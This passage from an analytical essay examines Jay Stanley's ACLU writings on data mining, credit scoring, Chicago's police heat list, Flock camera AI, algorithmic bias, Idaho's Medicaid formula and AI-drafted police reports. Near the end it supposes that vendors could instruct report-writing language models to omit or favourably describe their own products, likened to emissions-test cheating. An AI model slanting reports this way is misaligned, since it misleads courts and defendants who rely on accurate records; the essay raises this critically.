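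Other card issuers had done something similar. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*, produced in 2010 at Congress's request, found that six issuers had adjusted limits using details of purchases or the identity of a customer's mortgage lender, affecting about 320,000 cardholders over 25 months. For purchases, they mostly used broad categories, such as grocery stores, rather than particular shops. The average was almost 13,000 cardholders a month, but under 1,900 were affected in November 2009, the last month of the survey. Issuers told the Federal Reserve that bad publicity had discouraged the practice.

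The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, objected that the Federal Reserve had defined affected customers too narrowly. This criticism is fair because the count relied on the notices that lenders must send when they worsen a customer's terms. Those notices list at most four main reasons, so a customer whose shopping was the fifth reason would not be counted.

Nobody could establish whether the practice fell hardest on people who were already disadvantaged, as Stanley's fifth problem predicts. Lenders are not allowed to record the race of their credit card customers, and most do not keep current information on income. A cut in someone's credit limit could also make it harder to borrow elsewhere, because credit scores usually fall when people use a larger share of their available credit. If a person owes $2,000 and her limit is cut from $10,800 to $3,800, she goes from using 19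 percent of it to using 53 percent, so she looks riskier to the next lender without having borrowed more.

### Why searching for terrorists produces false alarms

Stanley had two objections to this kind of sorting, and he did not always separate them. One was that the predictions are often wrong. In his May 2012 post for the ACLU on whether big data was hype, he borrowed a point from the philosopher Susanne Langer, by way of the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, that a powerful new idea seems at first to explain everything and people learn only later where it applies. Stanley thought the security agencies were still in the first stage, and he looked forward to "less driven thinkers" there settling on a realistic view of data mining. In April he had been blunter, calling data mining "so ineffective at spotting true terrorists."

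He gave no figures in either post, but arithmetic supports him. If a fraction *b* of the population are plotters, and a test catches a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In an imagined country of 300 million people with 1,000 plotters, a test that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would find 990 plotters and raise about 3 million false alarms. Only about one flag in 3,000 would be right. For even half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 300,000. A real test would probably be less accurate than this one, because there are few real plots from which to learn a pattern.

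A flagged person is about 100 times more likely than average to be a plotter, so a defender of data mining could reply that the test still helps. That is a good argument for a next step that takes few resources and does no harm, but a poor one for a visit from the FBI or a place on a no-fly list.

The calculation depends on plotters being rare, so it applies much less to lending, where many borrowers miss payments. A bank can also check its predictions against millions of past accounts. If American Express was right that customers of certain shops had poor repayment records, Stanley needed a different objection to scoring people by where they shop.

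### When the prediction is right

Stanley stated his objection to this kind of scoring most clearly in February 2014, after learning that the Chicago police had a list of about 400 people they thought most likely to be involved in violence. He wrote in the ACLU's *Chicago Police “Heat List” Renews Old Fears About Government Flagging and Tagging* that even a statistically valid list could amount to guilt by association for someone who stays innocent. He thought it unfair to punish or disadvantage people for the groups they belong to or for "what other people in similar circumstances tend to do."

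Taken literally, this rules out too much. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers crash more, and the careful ones pay too. Even a bank that rejects an applicant for her own missed payments is generalizing from what earlier borrowers with missed payments did later. Miles Wernick, the engineer who designed the Chicago list, compared this kind of generalizing to medicine in a remark quoted by Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice. Not every smoker gets lung cancer, he said, but smoking dramatically increases the risk. The Federal Reserve warned that banning the use of purchase data to manage credit risk could be costly because it could block better methods.

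Stanley needed a way to tell wrongful cases from ordinary ones. He had suggested one in 2012, when he complained of inferences that "go far beyond anything that person can control or be aware of." A smoker can quit and a borrower can pay on time, but Johnson did not know which shop to avoid. The difference is real, but it cannot be the whole answer, because nobody controls their age and few people object when doctors screen older patients for cancer.

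Mother Jones (2009) proposed a different limit in a commentary on the American Express case. California did not let car insurers set rates by redlining, or charging by neighborhood, even though redlining probably "works." By the same reasoning, the magazine argued, card companies should not mine shopping histories to cut people's credit, though they could use the data to detect fraud. On this view, a society may refuse to use an accurate prediction because of whom it hurts. This argument fits Stanley's worry about stratification better than his talk of guilt.

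In the heat list post, Stanley proposed a more practical test, based on whether a flag would bring a person good things, such as support and a chance to escape crime, or bad things, such as surveillance and prejudiced encounters with the police. This test explains why cancer screening seems harmless. It also agrees with *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the Chicago list by RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016). They wrote that false positives matter less when a flag triggers something benign and cheap, and can become "a huge problem" when it triggers something invasive.

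For a later version of the list, the designers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people went on to be involved in gun violence within 18 months. Offering job training to all 400 might waste some places but would hurt nobody. Putting all 400 under surveillance would burden 284 people who were not going to be involved.

The test works best for the police, since the law is supposed to punish people for what they have done. It does less to settle Johnson's case, because a lender has to predict repayment somehow, and if it can't tell who is risky, its other customers may pay for the losses. Stanley's point about control and awareness is more useful here, because the lender could at least tell customers what counts against them.

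### What Chicago did with its list

Robert McDaniel, 22, found out he was on the list in July 2013, when a police commander came to his home. Gorner described the visit as cordial in *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, a Chicago Tribune story from that August. The commander told McDaniel not to commit any more crimes or he would face the consequences. Christopher Mallette, a criminal justice expert who came with her, offered people on the list job training and other services. Mallette later called this "the carrot and the stick" in an interview quoted in the AI Incident Database. By Stanley's test, the visit was both kinds of flag. McDaniel worried that his neighbors would take him for an informer.

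Stanley, citing the Tribune, wrote incorrectly that one man on the list, McDaniel, had "no criminal arrests." Gorner reported that McDaniel had several arrests, on suspicion of gambling, drug possession and domestic battery, and one misdemeanor conviction. The model used arrest records, so nobody without an arrest could have been on the list. But Stanley was right about the association. Gorner thought McDaniel had probably made the list because a childhood friend, once arrested with him on a marijuana charge, had died in a shooting.

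The first version of the model was very simple. As Saunders and colleagues explain, it used only two counts:

- people arrested alongside the person who later became homicide victims
- people one step further away, meaning victims who had been arrested alongside one of the person's own co-arrestees

It covered five years and gave recent links more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before, so some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. The designers doubted such figures and capped the score at "500+." Police officials then adjusted the list by hand, and in March 2013 they put 426 people on it. The officials who spoke to the Tribune said the model also weighed criminal records, parole status and drug arrests, but that does not match what the evaluators found.

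Of the 405 people killed in Chicago the following year, three were on the list. Its members died by homicide at a rate of 0.7 percent, 233 times the rate for the average resident but only about twice the rate for the 17,754 other people linked to a victim through arrests. The evaluators found no difference in the chance of being shot or killed between members and similar people whom the police had left off. Homicides fell across the city, but they had started falling before the list came out.

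The evaluators did find one difference. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, although this rests on nine arrests among members and five in the matched group. The model predicted who would be killed, but the police told the evaluators that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

Stanley warned that the list could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the police can find some offense by almost anyone they watch closely. The evaluation only partly supports him. Officers recorded more contacts with people on the list, but total arrests did not rise significantly, and the extra contacts did not explain the arrests for shootings. The police may simply have caught more people who had shot someone, which the evaluators considered a possible gain for justice.

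The help was harder to find. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings did not mention the list. Only one of the city's 22 districts ran a formal program of visits and letters, and in the others, being on the list mostly meant more contact with the police.

The department replied that the study covered an early version of the program, which had since "evolved greatly" (Fortune, 2016). That May the police superintendent had said that 78 percent of one weekend's homicide victims were on the list, according to *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016). The significance of that figure depends on how long the list was. The superintendent spoke of about 1,300 people, but after a lawsuit by the Chicago Sun-Times, the department released a database with more than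 398,000 entries, covering everyone the police had arrested and fingerprinted since 2013. In the RAND study, 79 percent of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list that long would include a large share of victims even if it predicted nothing.

In 2014 Stanley asked why the police should stop at 400 names rather than list 40,000 or give every citizen a risk score. The department later gave almost 400,000 people a score of up to 500. It stopped using the list in late 2019 and has since decommissioned it.

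One of Stanley's colleagues discussed race in a companion post, the ACLU's *When Big Data Becomes a Civil Rights Problem* (2014). The colleague argued that secret judgments based on personal information violate privacy, and that they are also a civil rights problem because they could discriminate by race. The colleague announced that the ACLU had joined civil rights and media justice groups in endorsing the "Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data." These called for an end to high-tech profiling, constitutional protections such as warrants that keep up with technology, and more individual control over personal information. The colleague also repeated a version of Stanley's mistake, saying that the man the police had visited "hadn't committed a crime."

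The evidence for the concern about race was stronger. The police stressed that the program used no racial data, but 56 percent of Black men in their twenties in Chicago had a score, compared with 6 percent of white men the same age.

### Flock and suspicious driving

McDaniel had been arrested with the friend whose death put him on the list, but Flock's license plate cameras let police link people who have merely driven past the same spot. The company pools plate records from across the country, and officers anywhere can search them. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (July 2025), Stanley pointed to features that others had overlooked. One alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states. Another, called Convoy Search, finds vehicles that often appear together. He objected that Flock was now generating suspicion as well as helping police investigate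 suspects.

Stanley asked whether any driving pattern is typical of criminals without also being typical of far more innocent people, which is the false alarm problem again. For example, drug traffickers cross state lines, but so do truckers, salespeople and divorced parents. Flock had not published its error rates, so nobody outside the company could answer him.

The following month, Stanley (2025) described in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* how the system's uses were spreading. Local officers had searched it on behalf of federal immigration agents, and a Texas officer had used it to look for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock planned to connect it to commercial data brokers so that police could "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person." Flock had also launched a network for companies to share lists of vehicles to watch for. Stanley compared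 these lists to the blacklists that employers once kept of union organizers. A driver on one could be at a disadvantage with many businesses at once, much as a borrower with a low credit score is with many banks.

In August 2026 WIRED reported on a Flock tool called OS Investigate, which the magazine's reporters had reconstructed from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's findings, reports that fourteen of the tool's ready-made searches need no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a time period and a behavior, such as visiting three or more shops in three days, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that match. *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026) reports that the tool also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often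 their vehicles appear at the same camera. Two strangers who commute at the same hour could rank highly. Stanley told Kresak that the tool crosses a line into "deciding who is suspicious."

Flock told WIRED that the tool was separate from its license plate product, was still in development with a small group of police partners, and might change before a wider release. It did not dispute the features WIRED had described. The reporters could not see what checks Flock applies on its own servers, so the finished tool may be more limited than the files suggest. Some of the tool's searches have ordinary uses, such as finding likely witnesses.

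Days earlier, Flock had announced new safeguards for its license plate database. It cut the default storage period to seven days, added lockouts for unusual activity, and said that by the end of 2026 officers would have to attach case codes to their searches. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* pointed out that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, called the safeguards a "crisis PR stunt."

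That is too dismissive, at least of the storage limit. Case codes and audits are aimed at officers who look up an ex-girlfriend. This is a serious problem. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) recounts that the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers misusing plate databases. But case codes and audits do little about an authorized search that returns innocent people. Deleting records does more, because software cannot find patterns in trips that are no longer stored. One OS Investigate search looks for the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over 14 days, and it would have only half its data if an agency kept the default seven-day limit. The rules Missouri's governor issued in September 2026 allow 30 days. Wyoming legislators have considered a bill that would give police three minutes to delete any plate unconnected to an investigation or violation,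 which would leave almost no patterns to search.

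## Opaque and biased algorithms, and who answers for them

A police officer who searches for cars that visited three shops in three days can at least state the rule, but machine learning often produces software with no written rule. Engineers give a program past examples, and it adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes millions of them, until its answers fit those examples. On June 28, 2012, two months after his list of eight problems, Stanley asked who should answer for what such software does (*Legal Responsibility As Computers Get More Unpredictable*, 2012).

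In a dispute over whether the First Amendment protects Google's search results, Eugene Volokh, a law professor arguing for Google, said that people write the algorithms and so decide what they produce. Stanley agreed that the law should treat a computer's output as the conduct of whoever controls the computer. But he thought the link between human decisions and computer output was already tenuous, since neural networks can work "even when their programmers do not understand why." He called this gap the "intent-output divide" and expected it to grow. He wrote that banks, insurers and governments would still have to answer for their computers' decisions, however the computers made them.

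Stanley supported the point about unpredictability with two ideas from computer science, but they prove less than he suggested. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Stephen Wolfram argued that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. A bank can still run its lending model on 10,000 test applicants before using it on real ones. This helps Stanley's conclusion, because a company that cannot predict what its software will do can still test it, and can decline to use it.

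Stanley did not say what answering for a decision would involve. Under US discrimination law, some claims require proof that an employer or lender meant to treat people differently. Disparate impact claims require only proof that a practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. If every claim required intent, a company could defend itself by saying it did not intend what its algorithm produced. An April 2025 executive order moved in that direction by telling federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though people can still sue under laws that allow such claims.

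### How a program that never sees race can discriminate

In the same 2012 post, Stanley wrote that defenders of airport body scanners had told him that at least the machines did not discriminate against Muslims. He agreed, and thought data mining might sometimes have the same advantage over people. But he predicted that computers would lose this advantage as they got smarter, and would pick up "quirks, lapses, and perhaps biases just like humans."

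He was more skeptical by March 2014. In a post for the ACLU, he imagined a man phoning his insurer to ask why it had canceled his policy. The representative first refuses to tell him, then admits that the company does not know. Stanley had read about a Google engineer who could not explain how Google's software had learned to recognize objects in photographs. He expected insurers to apply similar software to people's purchases, movements and health records.

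In the post, Stanley criticized what he called "algorithmic positivism," the belief that an algorithm is neutral because it looks only at facts. He thought computers could be less biased than people in some circumstances, but objected that simple rules, applied without discretion, can treat unusual cases unjustly, and that somebody has to choose which facts count and how much. He also repeated his prediction that complex systems would develop biases of their own. A program might find that soccer-playing 38-year-olds who like science fiction and French cooking are bad risks, and might be right, "even if those correlations are not fair."

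Stanley expected bias to arrive with complexity, but a very simple model can be biased too. In an invented example:

1. A lender receives 1,000 applications, 500 from Black people and 500 from white people. The city is segregated, so 400 of the Black applicants live in the north and 400 of the white applicants live in the south.
2. The lender's records show that 12 percent of past borrowers in the north defaulted, compared with 6 percent in the south.
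3. A model that sees addresses but not race learns to reject everyone from the north.
4. It rejects 400 Black applicants and 100 white ones.

In general, if *z* stands for whatever the model can see, the rejection rate for a group *g* is

P(reject | *g*) = Σ P(reject | *z*) × P(*z* | *g*), summed over all values of *z*

The model treats everyone with the same *z* alike, so race has no effect on the first term. But the second term differs between the groups, because they live in different places. Deleting addresses may not help much if shops, schools and job histories together reveal nearly the same information.

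The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* reports that algorithms set car insurance premiums at least 10 percent higher in minority zip codes than in majority-white ones. That gap alone does not show how much of it is unfair, since claims may cost more in some areas. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues gives clearer evidence of unfairness, in a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program did not use race, and it predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. As Stanley had said could happen, a correct prediction led to an unfair result, in this case because people had chosen to treat cost as a measure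 of need.

His 2012 concession therefore looks too generous. Even the body scanners turned out to be a poor example, because ProPublica reported in 2019 that they were prone to false alarms over hairstyles popular among Black women.

### Are human decisions any easier to check?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that human decisions are also opaque and biased. A loan officer who rejects an applicant may not give the real reason, and may not even know it. To measure bias among employers, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. The experiment showed a pattern across many employers, but it could not show why any one of them had ignored a particular résumé.

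Programs are easier to test than people. An auditor can submit the same application twice with one detail changed, and repeat this thousands of times. Programs can also be easier to correct, and faster to fix than thousands of doctors would be to retrain. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer to change what the hospital program predicted, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent.

This is a strong argument for using algorithms that outsiders can audit. It does little to help with secret programs, and being able to audit a program helps nobody until someone pays for an audit. A mistake in a program can also affect everyone it scores, not just the people who see one biased loan officer.

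### The Idaho budget formula

*Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) describes a real case with all these elements. The ACLU of Idaho represented about 4,000 adults with developmental and intellectual disabilities who received home care through Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. Richard Eppink, the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, told Stanley that people had begun calling him because the state had suddenly cut their yearly assistance by 20 or 30 percent. When he asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials said the method was a trade secret.

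The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the state to disclose the method. Eppink (2023) later told a US Senate committee, in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, that it was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. An assessor interviewed each person and recorded how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. The spreadsheet started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

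This calculation required only addition, but it was hard to determine where the amounts came from. The state had used statistical software to predict people's spending from their past spending and their assessments, and budgets fell after the state reran the analysis and revised the formulas. Officials could not explain why the new formulas cut some people's budgets so severely. Each official Eppink questioned under oath referred him to a colleague, until they had pointed "around in a circle."

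The state's data were poor. It started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more did not match any Medicaid number in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. Eppink told Stanley that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records. The court also put the unused share at 66 percent, but by the court's own count the software could use only 733 records, so 79 percent went unused. The state replied that the remaining sample was statistically large enough. That would be a good answer if the records had been lost at random, but the state's own analyst found that one populous region was underrepresented.

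State officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. While the state still let staff reconsider the results, staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. People with bad results were probably more likely to ask for a review, so that figure is not an error rate for the whole program. But the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. Eppink thought the experts who examined the formula had cost "probably $50,000," or about $12.50 for each person in the program. He told the Senate that the lawyers and paralegals had also put in more than 2,000 hours.

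In June 2015, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld an injunction against benefit cuts made without adequate notice, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith and Clifton, 2015). In March 2016, the district court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly.

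The same ruling supports the argument that people can be as opaque as machines. Anyone who appealed a budget first went to a program manager, who could raise it only if "health and safety" required more money. Nobody had defined the phrase, so the managers used their own judgment, and they didn't explain their refusals. The court ordered the state to write down its standards and give reasons. Experts could analyze the formula once they had it, but they had nothing comparable to examine in the managers' judgment. Still, human reviewers had corrected many of the formula's results.

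Idaho has struggled to replace the formula. Under a settlement, it agreed to finish a new system by 2020, and the judge later extended the deadline to June 2022. The state chose a new assessment whose publisher refused to let people in the program see the manual, even though it sold the manual on its website for $130. In August 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process," the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher still refused to share the manual, and a challenge to the ruling failed in 2024. The court then appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement.

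In September 2025, Idaho was still holding public sessions on how to choose an assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In November, the group's case page reported that the state had not yet put a fair system in place. In a January 2026 document in the records of the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state blames the delay on new concerns that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised in spring 2022, shortly before a planned launch. Those concerns may explain the second missed deadline, but not the first.

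### Secret formulas and inscrutable ones

Stanley presented the Idaho case as a pitfall of artificial intelligence, though it involved a spreadsheet. He defended the comparison in a later post, *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025), writing that many of the issues are much the same whether the algorithm is a neural network or "a formula in a spreadsheet." He is right about bad data and missing tests. Idaho's officials, like his imaginary insurer, could not even explain their own decisions, though they used no machine learning.

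It is less true of the remedies. Once a court order made Idaho's secret formula public, experts could read it and find what was wrong. If a neural network's millions of numbers were published, a rejected applicant still could not tell from them why she was rejected. The options for such a system are to test how it treats different people, replace it with a simpler model that people can follow, or keep it out of decisions that require reasons.

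A government can also stop using a secret algorithm without forcing its owner to disclose it. Eppink quoted a 2017 ruling on software that scored Houston's teachers, in which a federal court said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret algorithms, "while leaving the trade secrets intact." This remedy works whether a system is secret or inscrutable. But the Houston and Idaho rulings rest on due process, which binds only governments, so neither would help the man whose insurer canceled his policy.

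### Police reports written by AI

Large language models brought both problems into police work. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a white paper introduced in a post of December 10, 2024, states the ACLU's position as well as Stanley's own. It focuses on Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon. Draft One transcribes an officer's body camera audio, and an OpenAI language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer edits the report and swears that it is true.

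The transcript can introduce racial bias even without information about race, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English. Axon offered a setting that inserts absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the drafts. Its chief executive said most agencies did not want it.

Stanley's best argument applies even if the model is perfectly accurate. An officer's memory and a video are separate pieces of evidence, and each may include things the other missed. If software writes the report from the recording, a court has the recording and a summary of it, and reading the summary may alter what the officer remembers. An officer who made an illegal search could also use background sound he never heard at the time to justify it. Stanley suggested that officers dictate their own accounts for software to transcribe, and that the audio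 be kept. This would preserve the officer's memory and still save typing.

The instructions Axon gives the model were secret, and so was the first draft. An Axon executive told prosecutors, "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design," because storing it would create more "disclosure headaches." Disclosure is an obvious remedy here, as it was in Idaho. A defense lawyer with both versions could see what the officer changed without understanding how the model works. A California law that took effect in January 2026 adopts this remedy by requiring police to say when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft.

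Evidence on the quality of AI-drafted police reports is mixed. An ACLU post of May 2026 describes an experiment in which 92 senior officers read from a set of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were drafted with AI, but they rated those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. They had not witnessed the events, so they could judge only how accurate the reports seemed. The result (*p* = 0.038) is also fairly weak because it was one of five measures, and testing several makes a chance finding more likely. The experiment gives police little reason to expect better reports from AI, but it does not show that the AI reports contained more errors.

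In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (August 28, 2026), Stanley added that vendors may want to influence what the reports say. Vigilant, which makes license plate readers, had advised police in a training slideshow to leave the devices out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells software that drafts reports. Axon sells Tasers, which feature in many disputed arrests. Either company could instruct its model to omit its products or describe them favorably. Stanley doubted that any company was doing this yet, but argued that they have the motive and the opportunity. He compared the risk to Volkswagen's programming of its cars to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen was caught after outside researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road, and outsiders could test report software in a similar way if they had access to it.

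This complicates Stanley's 2012 rule, which he wrote as if the entity that "controls the computer" were also the one deploying it. A police department deploys Draft One, but Axon controls the instructions and OpenAI built the model. Holding only the department responsible would leave out the companies best able to find and fix a fault, but blaming only them would excuse the department for buying software it could not check.

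### Who controls the models, and what they have to explain

In an August 2025 post, Stanley asked "Who will AI empower?" He borrowed George Orwell's contrast between tanks, which are expensive and favor despots, and muskets, which ordinary people can own. ChatGPT had looked to him like a tank in 2022, but by 2025 he hoped that language models might be more like muskets, because more organizations could build them and some ran on personal computers. He feared that if a few companies controlled the models everyone used, they could filter what people learn and build in biases too subtle to detect.

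That September, he discussed open models as a safeguard in *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025). When developers publish a model, outsiders can test it for bias and censorship and sometimes alter it. Users found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the search company Perplexity retrained one to answer questions about them. Publishing a model makes it easier to test, but not much easier to explain. It would also do little to help a defendant if the police used an open model with secret instructions.

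Stanley's hope rested partly on technical trends. In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025), he judged that the gains from larger initial training runs were leveling off, but acknowledged that the situation was changing fast. Models have improved greatly since then. The best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones, so the largest companies still have an advantage, though not a monopoly.

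The United States has no general federal law that entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision. Whether one is required depends on who decides and what the decision is about. Government agencies that cut benefits have to satisfy due process, as Idaho found. Lenders have to give reasons, as American Express did to Kevin Johnson, even when their models are complicated. Colorado passed a broader law on AI decisions in 2024 but postponed it the next year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

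California's privacy regulator has gone further than most. Under rules it completed in 2025, businesses must, by January 1, 2027, start telling people when software makes significant decisions about them and, if asked, explain how it reached the result. The rules cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only where software substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them by having an employee genuinely review each case. They do not cover insurance, but many states require insurers to give a reason when they cancel a home or car policy, and the company in Stanley's dialogue could not have given one.
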